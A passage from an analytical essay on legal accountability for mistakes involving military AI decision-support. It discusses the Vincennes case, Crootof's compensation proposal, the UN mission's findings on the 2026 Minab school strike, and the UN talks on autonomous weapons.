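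Even a formal investigation may not settle how much blame belongs to the people and how much to the machine. Crootof writes that the combat system on the USS Vincennes marked the Iranian airliner with a fighter jet's icon in 1988 and that the crew deferred to it. Kahn and colleagues write that the system was right and the crew rejected its output. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's equipment had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. This supports Kahn and colleagues on that point, but 38 years later experts still cite the accident as an example of both too much trust in a machine and too little.

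The usual reply to Elish's worry is that a commander's duty is not reduced when other people or software take part in a decision. The ICRC insists that individuals and their commanders are responsible for legal judgements and cannot transfer that responsibility to a computer program. Orenstein also wants a human to remain accountable at the point of approval. If commanders could escape blame by pointing to the software, they would have less reason to learn how it works.

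This reply is convincing, but it does not justify putting all the blame on the commander, because one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. The commander can be fully responsible for ordering an attack without knowing what 0.9 meant, and an official who supplied an untested program can be fully responsible for supplying it. The commander should not take the blame for a hidden fault that a careful person in the same post could not have found. That blame belongs more with whoever could have found the fault or made it possible to find.

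### Crootof's case for accountability without a crime

Crootof wants accountability for accidents as well as for crimes. The United States called its 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, a "tragic incident", and the Kabul strike of 2021 a "tragic mistake". Crootof thinks that people who did not act wilfully should not be criminally liable, and that states should answer only for wrongful acts. But together these two rules leave civilians harmed by accidents without a legal remedy, and the force with little incentive to prevent the next accident.

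The proposed solution is to compensate harmed civilians even if nobody committed a crime. This would suit mistakes involving AI particularly well, because a family would not have to prove whether an analyst, a program or a general caused the error. American forces already make some voluntary payments, but Kumar notes that they do so without admitting wrongdoing or aiming to meet international standards for reparation.

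One objection is that a country that spends billions of dollars on a war might pay compensation for its mistakes and change nothing. States may also refuse to join a system that creates thousands of claims against them. Crootof does not expect compensation to eliminate accidents, only to add an incentive that careless leaders would find harder to remove. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan, which gives some reason to think that forces can learn from their accidents. Compensation is easier to justify as help for victims than as a deterrent, unless the payments are large or come with a public account of what went wrong.

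### Legal findings on Minab

Lawyers largely agree that the strike on the school in Minab was unlawful but disagree about whether it was a crime. Writing in March, Orenstein concluded that the failure to verify the target breached the duty of precautions, separately from any breach of the duty of distinction. The building was a fixed site, and anyone with commercial satellite images could have seen that its use had changed. But Orenstein thought the strike was probably not a war crime, since nobody who chose the target appeared to have known it was a school.

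Orenstein also asked whether anyone reassessed the situation between missiles. If the missiles arrived less than a minute apart, as the surviving teacher testified, there was almost no time to do so. The planners would have had to build in a pause beforehand to allow for a reassessment.

In April, more than 100 international law experts based in the United States said that the strike probably violated the law, and that it could be a war crime if those responsible had been reckless. Kumar of Human Rights Watch listed facts that might show recklessness, such as the choice of a school day for the attack and the school's years of online activity.

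In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and the city of Lamerd (A/HRC/63/61). Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the school building was "the intended point of impact", so the mission ruled out a stray missile or accidental damage from the attack on the base.

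The mission found no evidence of military use of the school. It also concluded that the failure to update the intelligence was worse than negligence, because the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (quoted in Reuters, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, 2026). President Trump's statement in June that nobody intentionally attacked a girls' school does not rebut this finding, since a person can be reckless without intending the result.

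Reuters adds that, according to the report, the Americans had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site but did not verify it sufficiently. AP does not mention this claim, which is hard to reconcile with the many reports of an old database label.

The finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. The mission interviewed 73 witnesses for the whole report and used satellite images and video, but it could not enter Iran, and the US government did not answer its requests for information. In a speech transcribed in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that the findings captured only part of the violations and that further investigation was needed.

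Calling the strike indiscriminate is also open to question. The term covers attacks not directed at a specific military objective, but these missiles apparently hit the intended building. The mission's reasoning makes more sense if attackers must establish what a building is before they can claim to be aiming at a military objective.

Part of the difference between Orenstein and the mission may come from later evidence, since CNN did not report the warnings about old intelligence until July. Whether those warnings made the risk "substantial" depends on whether one counts the risk per target or across the whole list. Suppose a commander approves 200 old entries without rechecking them, and each has a 2% chance of now being a civilian building. The risk for any one target looks small, but the commander should expect about four such mistakes, and the chance of at least one is 98% (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰).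 Commanders who approve a whole list should be held responsible for its combined risk.

The mission attributes awareness to the United States, which is enough for a finding about a state, but a criminal court would need to find that a particular person was aware. On the public evidence, the analyst who knew about the school did not order the attack, and the people who ordered it knew only that some of their data was old. A trial is unlikely in any case. Neither Iran nor the United States has joined the International Criminal Court, so the court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the case.

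The mission also called for full compensation, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The United States could pay this without waiting for anyone to be convicted, as it did after the embassy bombing.

### The international talks

One of the two tracks of UN talks on military AI falls under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. There, a group of governmental experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. Its latest mandate was to work out elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group decides by consensus, so any one state can block a result. It discusses only autonomous weapons, so even a strong agreement might not cover software that gives a reviewer a score.

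The General Assembly's discussions are broader and can include decision support. In December 2024 the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain at every stage of a system's life, and a year later it called for informal exchanges in Geneva during 2026. Its resolutions do not bind states. For now, a reviewer who is given an unexplained score of 0.9 is still governed mainly by Article 57 and its customary equivalent. States wrote Article 57 for people who could ask another person to explain how they reached an assessment.
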